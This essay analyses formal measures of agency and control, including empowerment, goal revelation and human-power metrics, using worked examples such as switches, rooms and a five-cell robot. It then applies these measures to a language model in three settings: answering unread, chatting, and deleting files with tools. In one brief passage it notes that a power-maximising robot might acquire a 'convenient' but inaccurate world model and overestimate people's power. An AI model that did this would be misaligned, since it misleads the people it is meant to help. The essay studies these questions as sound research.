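For example, suppose there are two goals and, whichever she pursues, she attains it nine times in ten. With ζ equal to 1, e is 0.1 and B is 0.53 bits. If she always attains the goal she pursues, B reaches log₂ N, the most that anyone could learn about her goal. High attainment therefore guarantees revelation and empowerment, but neither guarantees attainment.

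### Seven switches and four rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to achieve any of her possible goals. In their example, a person stands outside four rooms, next to a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position. She has three steps, and her goal can only be to enter one of the rooms. A robot can either let the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

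With the switches working, she can flip one of the seven or leave them alone at each of the three steps. This gives 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, sequences that an observer could tell apart, and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the rooms open, she can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, after which she stays there, or she can remain outside. This gives only 4 × 3 + 1, or 13, sequences.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can attain |
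|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| The four rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the switches and keep her out of every room. We can make the difference as large as we like by adding switches and steps. She could use the switches to signal which room she wants, but with four goals the signal could reveal at most 2 of the 9 bits.

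### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation does better than empowerment in this example, but it can stay the same even when a person stops getting what she pursues. Suppose she has two possible goals and an interface that gives her the one she pursues nine times in ten. Otherwise it fails in the same way for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. Each outcome identifies her goal as well as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but her attainment of both goals falls from 0.9 to 0. If the swap exchanges two buttons, her empowerment stays the same too.

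This example assumes she keeps pressing the same buttons. If she relearned the wiring, her attainment would return to 0.9. This is why a switch that is usually wrong had as much capacity as one that is usually right. An empowerment theorist can therefore say the swapped interface still gives her control and she lacks only knowledge. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a person who never adjusted would resemble the rewired thermostat. But people often don't have time to relearn, and someone whose car suddenly steers the wrong way is not in control of it at that moment.

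Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much outcomes reveal about people's goals. It holds when goals overlap and could be calculated from records of a system's use. It compares how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often they would attain it by chance. Suppose there are ten goals, people attain theirs 90% of the time, and an average outcome satisfies two of the ten. Outcomes then reveal at least 1.65 bits about people's goals. If people never attained the goal they pursued, the minimum would still be 0.32 bits, because consistently missing a goal also reveals something about it. Anyone using the minimum to check how much power people retain would therefore also need to look at the success rate.

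These examples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state, each of eight actions led to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce her goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must, and the averages were 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for goal revelation and 0.274 for B.

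Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and B agreed in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. When every outcome is a goal and nobody has scrambled the controls, empowerment seems to be a reasonable guide to the other measures. The simulation doesn't show how often real environments resemble the board of switches.

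### Deciding which outcomes count

Someone who prefers empowerment can answer the example of the switches by counting only the outcomes that matter. If we record only where the person ends up, the switches give her 0 bits. The open rooms give her log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, because she can enter any of the four or stay outside. This reverses the ranking, but someone had to decide that rooms matter and switches don't. We can't always base that decision on what the agent senses, since the person sees the switches clearly but doesn't care about them.

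Another answer is to accept the result. Someone with seven working switches does have a lot of influence over her surroundings, even if it is no use to her. Counting such influence is a poor guide for a robot that is supposed to help her, but it may be right for a definition of agency, because she is still acting when she flips a switch.

Measures based on attainment also depend on a judgement about what matters, because someone has to write the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting one goal into many versions gives it more weight. They suggest avoiding the choice by making every state a goal or, where several routes lead to the same state, every path. But this brings back the problem of the switches. In three steps, the person can produce 64 of the board's 128 possible arrangements, including the one she starts with. If every state is a goal, the working switches give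 her a power of 6 bits and the open rooms only 2.32, and counting paths also favours the switches. Attainment gave the better result earlier because the list of goals contained four rooms and no switches.

A system that maximised people's power could also exploit the freedom to choose the list of goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a related danger, in which training gives a robot a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world and of human behaviour. The robot might then overestimate how well people can attain their goals.

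Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot starts by weighting every goal equally, then gives more weight to those a person seems to have. If all the weight ended up on one goal, her power would depend only on how likely she is to reach it and how soon. Ignoring delay, this would rank situations in the same order as the expected utility of someone who values reaching the goal at 1 and everything else at 0. The weights therefore determine where a measure falls between control over many goals and success at one.

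## Having control and using it

Suppose three copies of the five-cell robot stand in cell 3, with a charger in cell 4. The first robot picks each move at random, the second never moves, and the third goes to the charger and stays there. Each could reach all five cells within two moves, so they have the same reachable set and the same empowerment. An obvious objection to defining agents by control is that these measures describe a position, not what anyone does in it. Abel and colleagues point out that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can bring about more outcomes. The same difference exists when both cars are parked with nobody inside.

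The utility account describes each robot differently. No goal predicts the first robot's moves better than guessing. The third behaves as if its goal were to be at the charger, and if someone moves the charger to cell 2, it goes there instead. The second is harder to classify, because a robot with the goal of being in cell 3 would also stay there. Pushing it into cell 2 helps distinguish the two, because a robot with that goal would return to cell 3, while this one stays in cell 2.

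### Counting only the control in use

A defender of control might measure realised control instead, as the information that flows from a robot's actual actions to its observations. This flow is the directed information, a sum of terms of the form I(A₁:ᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁). If the policy is deterministic, every term is zero:

1. A deterministic policy always starts with the same action, and its later actions depend only on earlier observations and actions.
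2. Anyone who knows the policy and the observations O₁:ᵢ₋₁ can therefore work out all the actions A₁:ᵢ.
3. Learning the actions then tells that person nothing new, so it can't reduce their uncertainty about Oᵢ.

The proof requires no assumptions about the environment. Its result is the mirror image of Abel and colleagues' result that no agent has plasticity in a deterministic environment.

The table shows this for the three robots on a dry floor. A path includes both cells that a robot visits in two moves, so the nine possible move sequences give nine different paths, or 3.17 bits.

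| Robot | Position after two moves | Potential control | Realised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | Any of the five cells | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Never moves | Cell 3 | 3.17 bits | 0 |
| Goes to the charger | Cell 4 | 3.17 bits | 0 |

Realised control separates the robots, but in the wrong way. The aimless robot gets the highest possible score, and the robot that reliably reaches the charger scores the same as the one that never moves.

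Making the wheels slippery doesn't solve the problem. If they slip one time in ten, the third robot still reaches the charger within two moves 99% of the time. Its second command depends on whether it slipped, so 0.47 bits of information flow from its observations to its actions, but none flows from its actions to its observations.

A definition that requires realised control excludes every deterministic system. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would not be an agent, however often it won, but it could become one by tossing a coin between two equally good openings. Abel and colleagues' two-sided criterion also excludes deterministic systems if we apply it only to the system's own policy. Applying it to all possible policies avoids this, but then we are again measuring the control available from the system's position rather than the control the system uses.

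A deterministic policy can still carry information if something other than the robot's observations varies. Suppose an engineer programs the third robot to go to one of the five cells, chosen at random. Once the robot has its target, it has no further choice to make, but someone who doesn't know the target learns 2.32 bits from where it stops. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' goal revelation works this way. It counts the purposeful robot's control, but it requires a list of goals to start from.

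### Why no goal recommends the most informative policy

Achieving a system's full empowerment usually means choosing actions at random, with particular probabilities. For the worn switch, whose "off" position always works and whose "on" position lights the lamp half the time, empowerment is highest when "on" is chosen 40% of the time. Someone who wants a particular outcome has no use for this mixture, because they should always choose "on" for light or "off" for darkness.

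Randomly mixing actions can't yield a higher expected utility than the best action alone, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its actions. A person who doesn't care whether a lamp is on may be willing to choose "on" 40% of the time, but has no reason to prefer that to any other percentage. Information, however, depends on what someone might have done as well as what they did, so a person who always does the same thing sends none, even if it is the best thing to do.

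Some goals call for variety, such as sending a message by lamp or keeping an opponent guessing in Matching Pennies. But these goals concern what another person learns, so they don't make the mixture a sensible way to light a room.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) give an example with two states and two actions. In one state the action determines the next state, and in the other it makes no difference. They searched through policies in steps of 0.01 to find which had the most realised empowerment and which had the most plasticity. Under the policy with the most empowerment, the agent chooses at random in both states, and where its choice matters, it stays two thirds of the time and leaves one third of the time. The policy with the most plasticity is deterministic. When they trained an agent to maximise plasticity, it ended with about 0.92 bits of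 plasticity and no empowerment.

### A schedule that looks like a choice

Empowerment calculations also depend on what the modeller labels as an action. In the preprint *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) describes a small world where an external schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. A correct model treats the schedule as part of the environment, which gives the agent 0 bits of empowerment. If the modeller mistakes the schedule for the agent's action, the calculation gives 1 bit.

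It is easy to wrongly credit a street lamp on a timer with control over when it comes on. Calculating capacity means asking what would happen if the input were different, and a different schedule would change when the lamp comes on, but nothing in the lamp can change the schedule. Watching the lamp for longer wouldn't reveal the error. An experimenter could reveal it by holding the timer fixed and varying everything the lamp itself could do, which would have no effect on when it comes on.

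The random robot raises the same problem. If it gets its random numbers by radio, the 3.17 bits belong to whoever runs the transmitter. A system can also be active without having control. Tsiokos describes one that keeps changing state but has only one action available, so its empowerment is zero over one, two and three steps.

### Three replies

Defenders of the control account can answer that agency is a capacity, and that a system can have a capacity without using it. A woman who stays in an unlocked room can still leave, and the robot that never moves can still roll. Abel and colleagues quote Philippe Capdepuy's remark about empowerment that "The actual controller of the agent is not considered", so on this view empowerment was never meant to distinguish the three robots.

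A measure of capacity can still reflect some facts about the agent, such as its skill. In a simulation by Tsiokos, an agent moves around a ring, and greater skill makes its moves more reliable. At three levels of skill, its median two-step empowerment was 0.73, 1.00 and 1.34 bits. But two equally skilled robots get the same score even if one heads for the charger and the other wanders.

It is also unclear whether the capacity belongs to the robot's motor or to its program. Abel and colleagues note that limits on a system's memory or computing power can reduce its empowerment by reducing the set of policies it could follow. If the second robot's set contains only the policy of staying, it has no unused control.

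Another reply is to require that behaviour depend on its consequences. Plasticity alone does not ensure this. Lucas and Precup trained an agent to maximise plasticity in a grid with two rooms. In one room it could move freely, and in the other every action took it to a random cell. The agent headed for the random room, where it had the most to react to but no control over where it went.

Kenton and colleagues' stricter test is whether a policy would change if its actions had different effects. It classifies all three robots correctly. Only the one that heads for the charger would change its commands if someone reversed its motor, provided it could find out about the change. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but the test also includes a condition about preference, so it no longer defines agents by control alone.

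The remaining reply is to add a principle that agents seek control, so that a control account can predict behaviour. A robot that maximized its two-move empowerment would stay in cell 3, so it would look just like the robot that never moves. But if it were pushed into cell 1, it would return to the middle.

This principle excludes too much to serve as a definition of agency. A robot whose only charger is in the trap at cell 5 gives up all its control by going there, and a person who joins a strict religious order gives up some, but both are still acting as agents. The principle also makes control something to maximise, so an agent that follows it is a utility maximiser with an unusual utility function.

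### Whether people want control for itself

The principle might still be true of people and animals, even if it doesn't define agency. It is hard to test because control is also useful for other goals. Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments, so a creature that cared only about food would often seek control as well.

Experiments with artificial agents show that rewarding an agent for control can help it learn when other rewards are rare. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained agents in small grid worlds where the only reward came at the end of the task. Some agents also received a bonus, either for a quantity related to empowerment or for novelty. The table gives the average number of time steps before an agent succeeded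 consistently, over ten training runs, with failures counted as ten million steps.

| Task | No bonus | Empowerment bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6,700,000 | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| Unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 2,700,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Find a key, then a ball | 250,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |

The empowerment bonus clearly helped in the first task and helped a little in the third, but in the second the differences between the agents were not statistically significant. These results suggest why evolution might have given animals a desire for control even if only food and safety ultimately mattered. They don't show that agents seek control without being rewarded for it.

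It is easy to confuse whether people choose control when it brings no extra reward at the time with why they have that preference. A desire for control might be a separate motive in the way hunger is, even though hunger exists because eating keeps animals alive.

In a review, Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, argues that theories based on the value of actions mix up what actions do with how much someone currently wants the results. She proposes *instrumental divergence* as an index of agency. It measures how different the outcomes of two available actions are. If T₁(o) and T₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o under each action, and T*(o) is their average, then

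ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log₂ [T₁(o) / T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂ [T₂(o) / T*(o)]

This equals the mutual information between action and outcome when someone uses both actions equally often, so it can't exceed one-step empowerment.

Liljeholm illustrates the idea with food and water. Suppose that at one place, one lever delivers food 80% of the time, another delivers water 80% of the time, and both otherwise deliver nothing. Their divergence is 0.8 bits. At a second place, both levers deliver food 80% of the time, so their divergence is zero. A woman who is equally hungry and thirsty has no reason to prefer either place for a single pull of a lever. But if she stays all day and is hungry half the time and thirsty the other half, she can get what she wants 80% of the time at the first place and only 40% at the second, so expected reward fully explains why she should choose the first.

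Norton and Liljeholm tested whether people value divergence beyond the money it brings. Participants chose between gambling rooms while a scanner measured their brain activity. The rooms differed in their payoffs and in how much the available gambles diverged. In some rooms participants could choose gambles freely, and in others they had to alternate between them, which let the researchers check whether people simply liked varied outcomes.

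A model that treated divergence under free choice as an extra reward predicted people's choices better than models based only on the average or the highest payoff. Activity in two areas of the prefrontal cortex also tracked the model's values. This supports treating control as a separate motive, at least in the sense that money alone did not explain the choices. Liljeholm suggests that divergence may have acquired its value because flexible control brings more reward in the long run. If so, reward could explain why the motive exists without explaining each choice.

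The animal evidence in her review is less direct. Rodents' choices depend on how much more likely a reward is if they act than if they don't. This shows that they are sensitive to their control over rewards, but an animal that cared only about rewards would be too.

In a much larger study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed records from 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, who start with four elements and can combine them into as many as 720 objects. Players tended to create elements that opened up more combinations. The size of the data set makes this good evidence about how people explore, but it is weaker evidence for control as a separate motive, because someone who wanted to discover as many objects as possible would also start with the elements that combine most widely.

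In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 26 children and 24 adults play *Crafter*, a game of gathering materials and making tools, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or a score. In both groups, players with higher empowerment reached more of the game's hidden milestones. The same was true of players who visited a wider variety of states, so empowerment was not the only possible explanation.

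The measure of empowerment also makes the correlation hard to interpret. The researchers calculated each player's total from the results that player had seen, and counted untried actions as giving no control. Trying more things could therefore raise the total whatever the player wanted, so a high score can be a side effect of curiosity. Artificial agents trained to seek novelty ended with higher empowerment than the children, although they were not rewarded for empowerment.

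In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) define a sense of control as how ready someone is to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet, and show that the right measure depends on what the person wants to maximise. The table applies their three measures to two simple rooms. In room A, each of two actions leads to a different cell with certainty. In room B, each of two actions leads to one of two cells with equal probability, and all four cells are different.

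| Objective | What to count | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Distinct actions | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a guaranteed reward | Cells that some action is sure to reach | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of a possible reward | Cells that some action might reach | 2 | 4 |

If a coin appears at random in one of eight cells, an agent has a 1 in 4 chance of collecting it in either room. In room A, the agent can always reach the coin if it appears in one of two cells. In room B, the agent can reach it in any of four cells, but the best action succeeds only half the time. An agent whose utility depends only on coins therefore has no reason to prefer either room.

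In their experiment, 71 people made 132 choices between rooms that varied in this way, knowing that the experimenter would then pick the best available action for them. The number of actions alone best explained the choices of 17 people. Expected reward predicts this pattern as long as no two actions lead to the same place. The choices of another 50 fitted a more flexible measure, which adds up how reachable each cell is and has a setting for how much certainty matters. About two thirds of the 50 preferred more cells that they might reach, and a third preferred cells they were sure to reach. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power has a similar form, but it requires ζ to be greater than 1, which builds in the minority's preference for certainty.

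Expected reward doesn't seem to fully explain these 50 people's preferences. But some of them may have misjudged the odds, since four cells can look like a better chance than two. Modirshanechi and colleagues also asked participants which room they preferred for collecting gold, so the experiment can't show whether people would care about control with nothing to collect.

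## Where the agent ends and what it could have done

We have to decide which parts count as the five-cell robot and which moves it could have made before we can measure what it controls or infer what it wants. A reachable set or a channel capacity depends on a list of actions. So does expected utility, because an agent can only pick the best action from a set of alternatives. In most of the examples so far, the modeler supplied the boundary and the list.

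### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame. They argue that each of the four conditions they took from Barandiaran and colleagues depends on a choice that the facts about the system don't settle.

An agent's boundary can reasonably go in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick is arguably part of what senses and acts when she uses it to feel her way across a dark room, but it is one more object in the room when she examines it. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that agents can extend their thinking into their surroundings and that agency can be spread over a social network. The boundary may also move. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and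 observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding. For example, a learner driver turns the wheel and then sees where the car goes, but for a practised driver, turning the corner may be a single action.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary affects claims about the best a system could achieve, but not about how well it actually does. For example, when a program learns to play a video game from the screen, engineers usually shrink the image first. The shrinking step could count as part of the game or part of the program. Moving it from one to the other can change which policy counts as the best one, because the full image may contain details that the small one loses. But it doesn't change the average score of any particular policy, which anyone can measure by letting the program play many games.

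Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The energy comes from the ball and its operator, even though someone could describe falling as the wall's action. A bird, by contrast, flaps its own wings. An observer has to trace causes to tell the two cases apart, and the result can depend on which variables the causal model includes.

Every system fits some goal, as the example of the rock lying in a field showed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, for instance, fits the goal of doing so. Which goals count as meaningful therefore depends on the principle an observer uses to rule out trivial ones.

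Adaptation raises a similar problem. A policy that maps each state to an action adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but the rule itself never changes. An ordinary thermostat had plasticity but failed Kenton and colleagues' test because its rule is fixed.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work. Parts of the argument are also too weak to support the conclusion. They claim only that two plausible causal models disagree about the source of action in some cases, so there may be other systems on which every plausible model agrees. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice between several reasonable options need not be arbitrary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) claims more modestly that interpretations may vary with the level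 of agency an observer assumes.

### Two boundaries for one robot

Suppose the five-cell robot has a controller that sends one of three commands, "left", "stay" or "right", to a motor that fails half the time. When the motor fails, the wheels don't turn. If we draw the agent's boundary at the commands, the motor is part of the environment. If we draw it at the wheels, the motor is part of the agent, and the actions are the movements of the wheels. The table compares the two boundaries for a robot that is in cell 3 and can make one move, with a charger in cell 4. The last row assumes that the controller always sends "right".

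| | Boundary at the commands | Boundary at the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Send "left", "stay" or "right" | Turn left, stand still or turn right |
| Cells it can reach | 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cells it can guarantee reaching | 3 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cells it can both ensure and prevent reaching | None | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Goal-directedness towards the charger | 1.10 | 0.06 |

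The robot behaves the same way in both columns, but of the quantities compared, only its reachable set stays the same. Measured from the commands, its empowerment is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, which the controller achieves by using each command a third of the time. Measured from the wheels, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because each movement leads to a different cell with certainty. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power happens to give the same two numbers if ζ is 2.

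The figure for the wheels is too high because it assumes that they could turn in two out of three moves, when this motor lets them turn in only half. If we allow only the movements that the controller and motor can produce together, the figure falls to 1.5 bits, and 1 bit of that comes from the motor's random failures.

The last row uses MacDermott and colleagues' measure, with a utility of 1 for being at the charger after the move and 0 otherwise. A controller that always sends "right" gets the highest possible score for a choice among three options. But an observer who counts wheel movements as actions sees a robot that stands still half the time when it could have gone to the charger, and concludes that it is only weakly directed toward that goal. The utility account therefore depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn as much as the control account does.

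We could move the boundary further. Jiang points out that every reinforcement learning problem has an equivalent version in which nothing happens by chance. If the robot is a simulation, its motor failures come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose next number follows from its current state. If the controller could see that state, it would have 1.58 bits of empowerment when the motor was about to work and none when it was about to fail, or 0.79 bits on average.

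All these versions separate an agent whose policy stays fixed from a world that changes. But a real agent is part of the world, so its actions can change its own policy. If the robot rolled under a leaking pipe and the water damaged its controller, it might then choose commands differently. A model with only five states can't represent this. The modeller could include the controller's condition in the state, but that would move part of the agent into its environment.

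Another approach is to start with the whole system and then look for the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss Flint's proposal, which defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The robot, its motor and the row of cells might together form such a system, since the robot usually ends up at the charger wherever it starts. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent. Flint also suggests asking whether the system can be redirected to another target, but Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any part would change the outcome.

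### What a machine with fixed rules could have done

Suppose the robot's program always directs it towards the charger. With the charger in cell 4, the robot sends "right" from cell 3 every time, so in one sense it could not have gone left. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, grants that in one sense of "can", determinism means nobody can do anything except what they actually do. He argues that decision theory needs a different sense. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, while a hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on what she believes and wants. This difference remains even if earlier causes determined the hiker's beliefs and desires.

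Formal accounts explain the robot's alternatives in at least three ways. One, used in Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, is to take choice as basic and not explain where the agent's options come from. This avoids any dispute about determinism. But a modeller can give the robot that always moves right one option or three, and nothing in the theory determines which is correct. The environment gets its options in the same way, so saying that the weather or the agent's choice could have been different means only that the modeller listed an alternative.

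Another explanation is that "the robot could have gone left" means it would have gone left if its command had been set to "left" from outside. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that determines its value. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone, so it makes sense even when the equations are deterministic. Empowerment relies on this idea, and an engineer can make such an intervention by sending a signal to the motor.

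The disadvantage is that interventions are too easy to find. An engineer could send "left" to the motor of the robot that always moves right, although its program never would. This would show that the motor can move the robot left, but not that the program could select that move. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made after a system has settled on its policy from those it can learn about and adapt to. Sending a signal to the motor is the first kind. Moving the charger to cell 2 and letting the robot find out is the second, and only the robot that seeks the charger would respond by going left.

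The remaining explanation is that an agent's options are whatever it treats as open while it deliberates. A chess program's move may be determined in advance, but the program still selects it by comparing it with others. This is the kind of agency that Adlam and colleagues set out to explain. Under this explanation, the robot that always moves right has no alternatives, because it compares nothing. Neither does a thermostat, so someone who counts thermostats as agents would have to reject the explanation.

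An agent can deliberate about things it can't do, so Schwarz counts a decision as available only if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about. By this standard, the robot that seeks the charger could have gone left, because it would have done so if it had believed the charger was on the left. Schwarz admits that "possible variation" is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation in the desires of someone with a severe fear of them.

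### The options in expected utility theory

Expected utility theory needs a list of the things an agent can do. Schwarz argues that this list is hard to write because each act has many descriptions, and the choice of description affects the act's expected utility.

In his example, someone finds a blueberry but suspects it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" can't be one of her options, because assuming that she eats a blueberry makes the chance of poisoning almost zero and leaves out the risk that worries her. "Eat something" is too vague, because it doesn't distinguish the berry from a cracker in her bag. A good description of an option must therefore include nothing she is unsure of but still distinguish it from her other options.

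Even the description of a simple movement can include something the agent doesn't control. Suppose the five-cell robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to its motor being permanently broken. It values a working motor at 10 and a broken one at 0, and moving right would lower its utility by 1 with no benefit. If "move right" is an option, its expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9, because the robot can move right only if its motor works. Staying where it is has an expected utility of only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot would move, as if moving could repair the motor. If the option is instead "send the command to move right", its expected utility is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2, and the robot sensibly stays where it is.

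This suggests describing options as inner acts, such as trying or deciding. Schwarz finds three difficulties with that:

1. Inner acts may not be specific enough. An experienced marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. "Decide to hit the target" doesn't pick out one of them, and he couldn't recognise a description of the exact forces in his joints.
2. People can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have really decided anything.
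3. Something outside the agent may prevent a decision. A demon might watch someone's brain and strike her down just before she decides to turn left.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an option is a set of probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance of moving left and a 0.2 chance of staying. But a robot would need a way to work out these probabilities and update them when it learns that the floor is slippery.

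Schwarz concludes that no ordinary proposition about the world can serve as an option. He gives each motor command, or each comparable state in a person, a tag that describes nothing. The agent's tag for a command L is L*. Choosing L* triggers L, and the agent learns from experience that it usually then moves left. On a slippery floor, it can assign a lower probability to moving left without changing its list of options. Artificial intelligence researchers already model robots roughly this way.

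This solution puts the boundary at the commands, but it requires knowing which states are the commands. Schwarz notes that a hierarchy of control systems seems to operate when a person moves a limb, and he treats everything below the top level as machinery that carries out the decision. Someone else might draw the line lower. Schwarz also restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, so his solution excludes the demon without explaining how to handle it.

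The problem also affects attempts to derive utilities from choices. Whether a person says "yes" depends on whether someone has offered her cake or a saucer of mud, so "saying yes" has no stable place in her preferences. Savage's theory avoids this by defining her preferences over functions from states of the world to outcomes, but an observer only sees her say "yes". To work out which function she chose, the observer needs to know what she thought would happen if she said it. Savage's theorem can't provide this information because it takes her preferences over the functions as given.

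### Whether agency is in the eye of the observer

Agency can be objective even if the boundary, the options and the test for goals all depend on a choice. Speed is also relative, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a train moves at walking pace relative to the train and much faster relative to the ground. Similarly, the robot's empowerment is 0.58 bits if we draw the boundary at its commands and 1.58 bits if we draw it at its wheels, so 1.58 would be a wrong answer for the commands.

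An example from Kenton and colleagues shows that some descriptions are also wrong. In a common design for learning systems, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an *actor* picks an action on the critic's advice. A detailed causal model contains two agents, since the actor's goal is to follow the advice and the critic's is to give accurate advice. A coarser model leaves out some variables and contains one agent that tries to get reward. Both models are accurate. But a third model, which includes the actor's choice without treating the actor as an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues' experiments would reveal this error.

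The comparison with speed has limits. Physicists have general rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Anyone who knows how often the robot's motor fails can calculate both figures in that case, but nobody has such a general rule for agency. Abel and colleagues' frames also include standards for what counts as a goal and as adaptation. Choosing a boundary is like choosing whether to measure speed from the train or from the ground, while choosing a standard for goals is more like deciding what "speed" means. If someone adopted the standard that nothing made of metal has goals, it would follow objectively that no robot is an agent. The reply from physics therefore works well for measures of control with a stated boundary, but it can't settle disputes about what a goal is.

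### Rules for choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues leave open which rules for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become such a rule, which would select the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does. For the robot with the unreliable motor, this rule favours drawing the boundary at the commands, since "it wants the charger" predicts every command but only half of the wheel movements. But both boundaries work equally well for someone who only wants to predict whether the robot will reach the charger within ten moves.

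Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to produce its own boundary, so the observer doesn't choose where a living cell ends. This requirement doesn't settle where the robot ends, because a factory made both its controller and its wheels.

A boundary could also be a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside and the outside. Someone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about one side by learning about the other. If we ignore its sensors, the robot has at least two Markov blankets. The commands separate the controller from everything else, and the wheel movements separate the controller and motor from the robot's position. Requiring a Markov blanket excludes many bad boundaries, such as one around the controller and the left half of the floor, but it doesn't determine which of these two to use.

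Someone could also use only quantities that are the same for every boundary, such as the average reward that a fixed policy earns. Jiang shows that parts of reinforcement learning theory don't need boundary-dependent quantities, but doesn't recommend always avoiding them, partly because they make the mathematics easier. Avoiding them would be a greater loss for a definition of agency, because empowerment and the best available policy both depend on the boundary.

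If none of these rules settles where the agent ends, the purpose of the question may. An engineer who wants to improve the robot's program should measure control from the commands, because the program can't make the motor work. Someone comparing motors should hold the program fixed and measure how reliably each motor turns commands into movement.

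## Whether an AI system can be said to act

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Other software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so the probabilities it assigns change only when the text does.

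The formal accounts of agency give different verdicts on the same model depending on what surrounds it. Suppose we use one model in three settings:

1. It answers a question that a script generated, and nobody reads the answer.
2. It converses with a user, who reads each message and replies.
3. It runs software tools over many steps. For example, it lists the files on a server, deletes the duplicates and checks the result.

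The table treats the model, the software that picks its tokens and the text it is writing as one system.

| Account | Unread answer | Conversation | Tools over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes it can guarantee | What its answer contains | What its messages contain | The results of any command that can't fail |
| Empowerment | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0, and often much higher |
| Two-sided criterion | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
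| Adaptation test | Not an agent | Agent if it changes its replies when their effects change | Agent if it changes its commands when their effects change |
| Utility account | No goal beyond the text | Some goals may predict its replies | The assigned task may predict its commands well |

### Why the verdicts differ

The unread answer changes only a log file. The model can guarantee that the file contains a certain sentence, but nothing it later observes depends on what it wrote, so its empowerment is 0. This result depends on where we draw the boundary between the model and its environment. The model reads its own earlier tokens, so if we count the text as part of its environment, it has a lot of empowerment over what it reads next. The script's question also affects what the model writes, which gives it plasticity, so with that boundary it would pass the two-sided criterion of Abel and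 colleagues. People can lack empowerment too, such as a donor who gives anonymously and never learns how the money was used.

In a conversation, a model can have empowerment without being able to guarantee an outcome. Suppose the model can ask a user for her name or her age, and she ignores one message in ten. When she replies, her answer shows which question the model asked, so the model has 0.9 bits of empowerment. But it can't guarantee that she will tell it her name. The two-sided criterion counts both the model and the user as agents. The same symmetry made the thermostat's room count as an agent, but here it seems harmless.

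With tools, the model can have far more control. If it can delete any combination of ten files, it can produce 1,024 different results, which is 10 bits of control. If the server might crash before a command runs, the model can't guarantee that it will delete a particular file, but it can still guarantee that it won't, by never sending the command.

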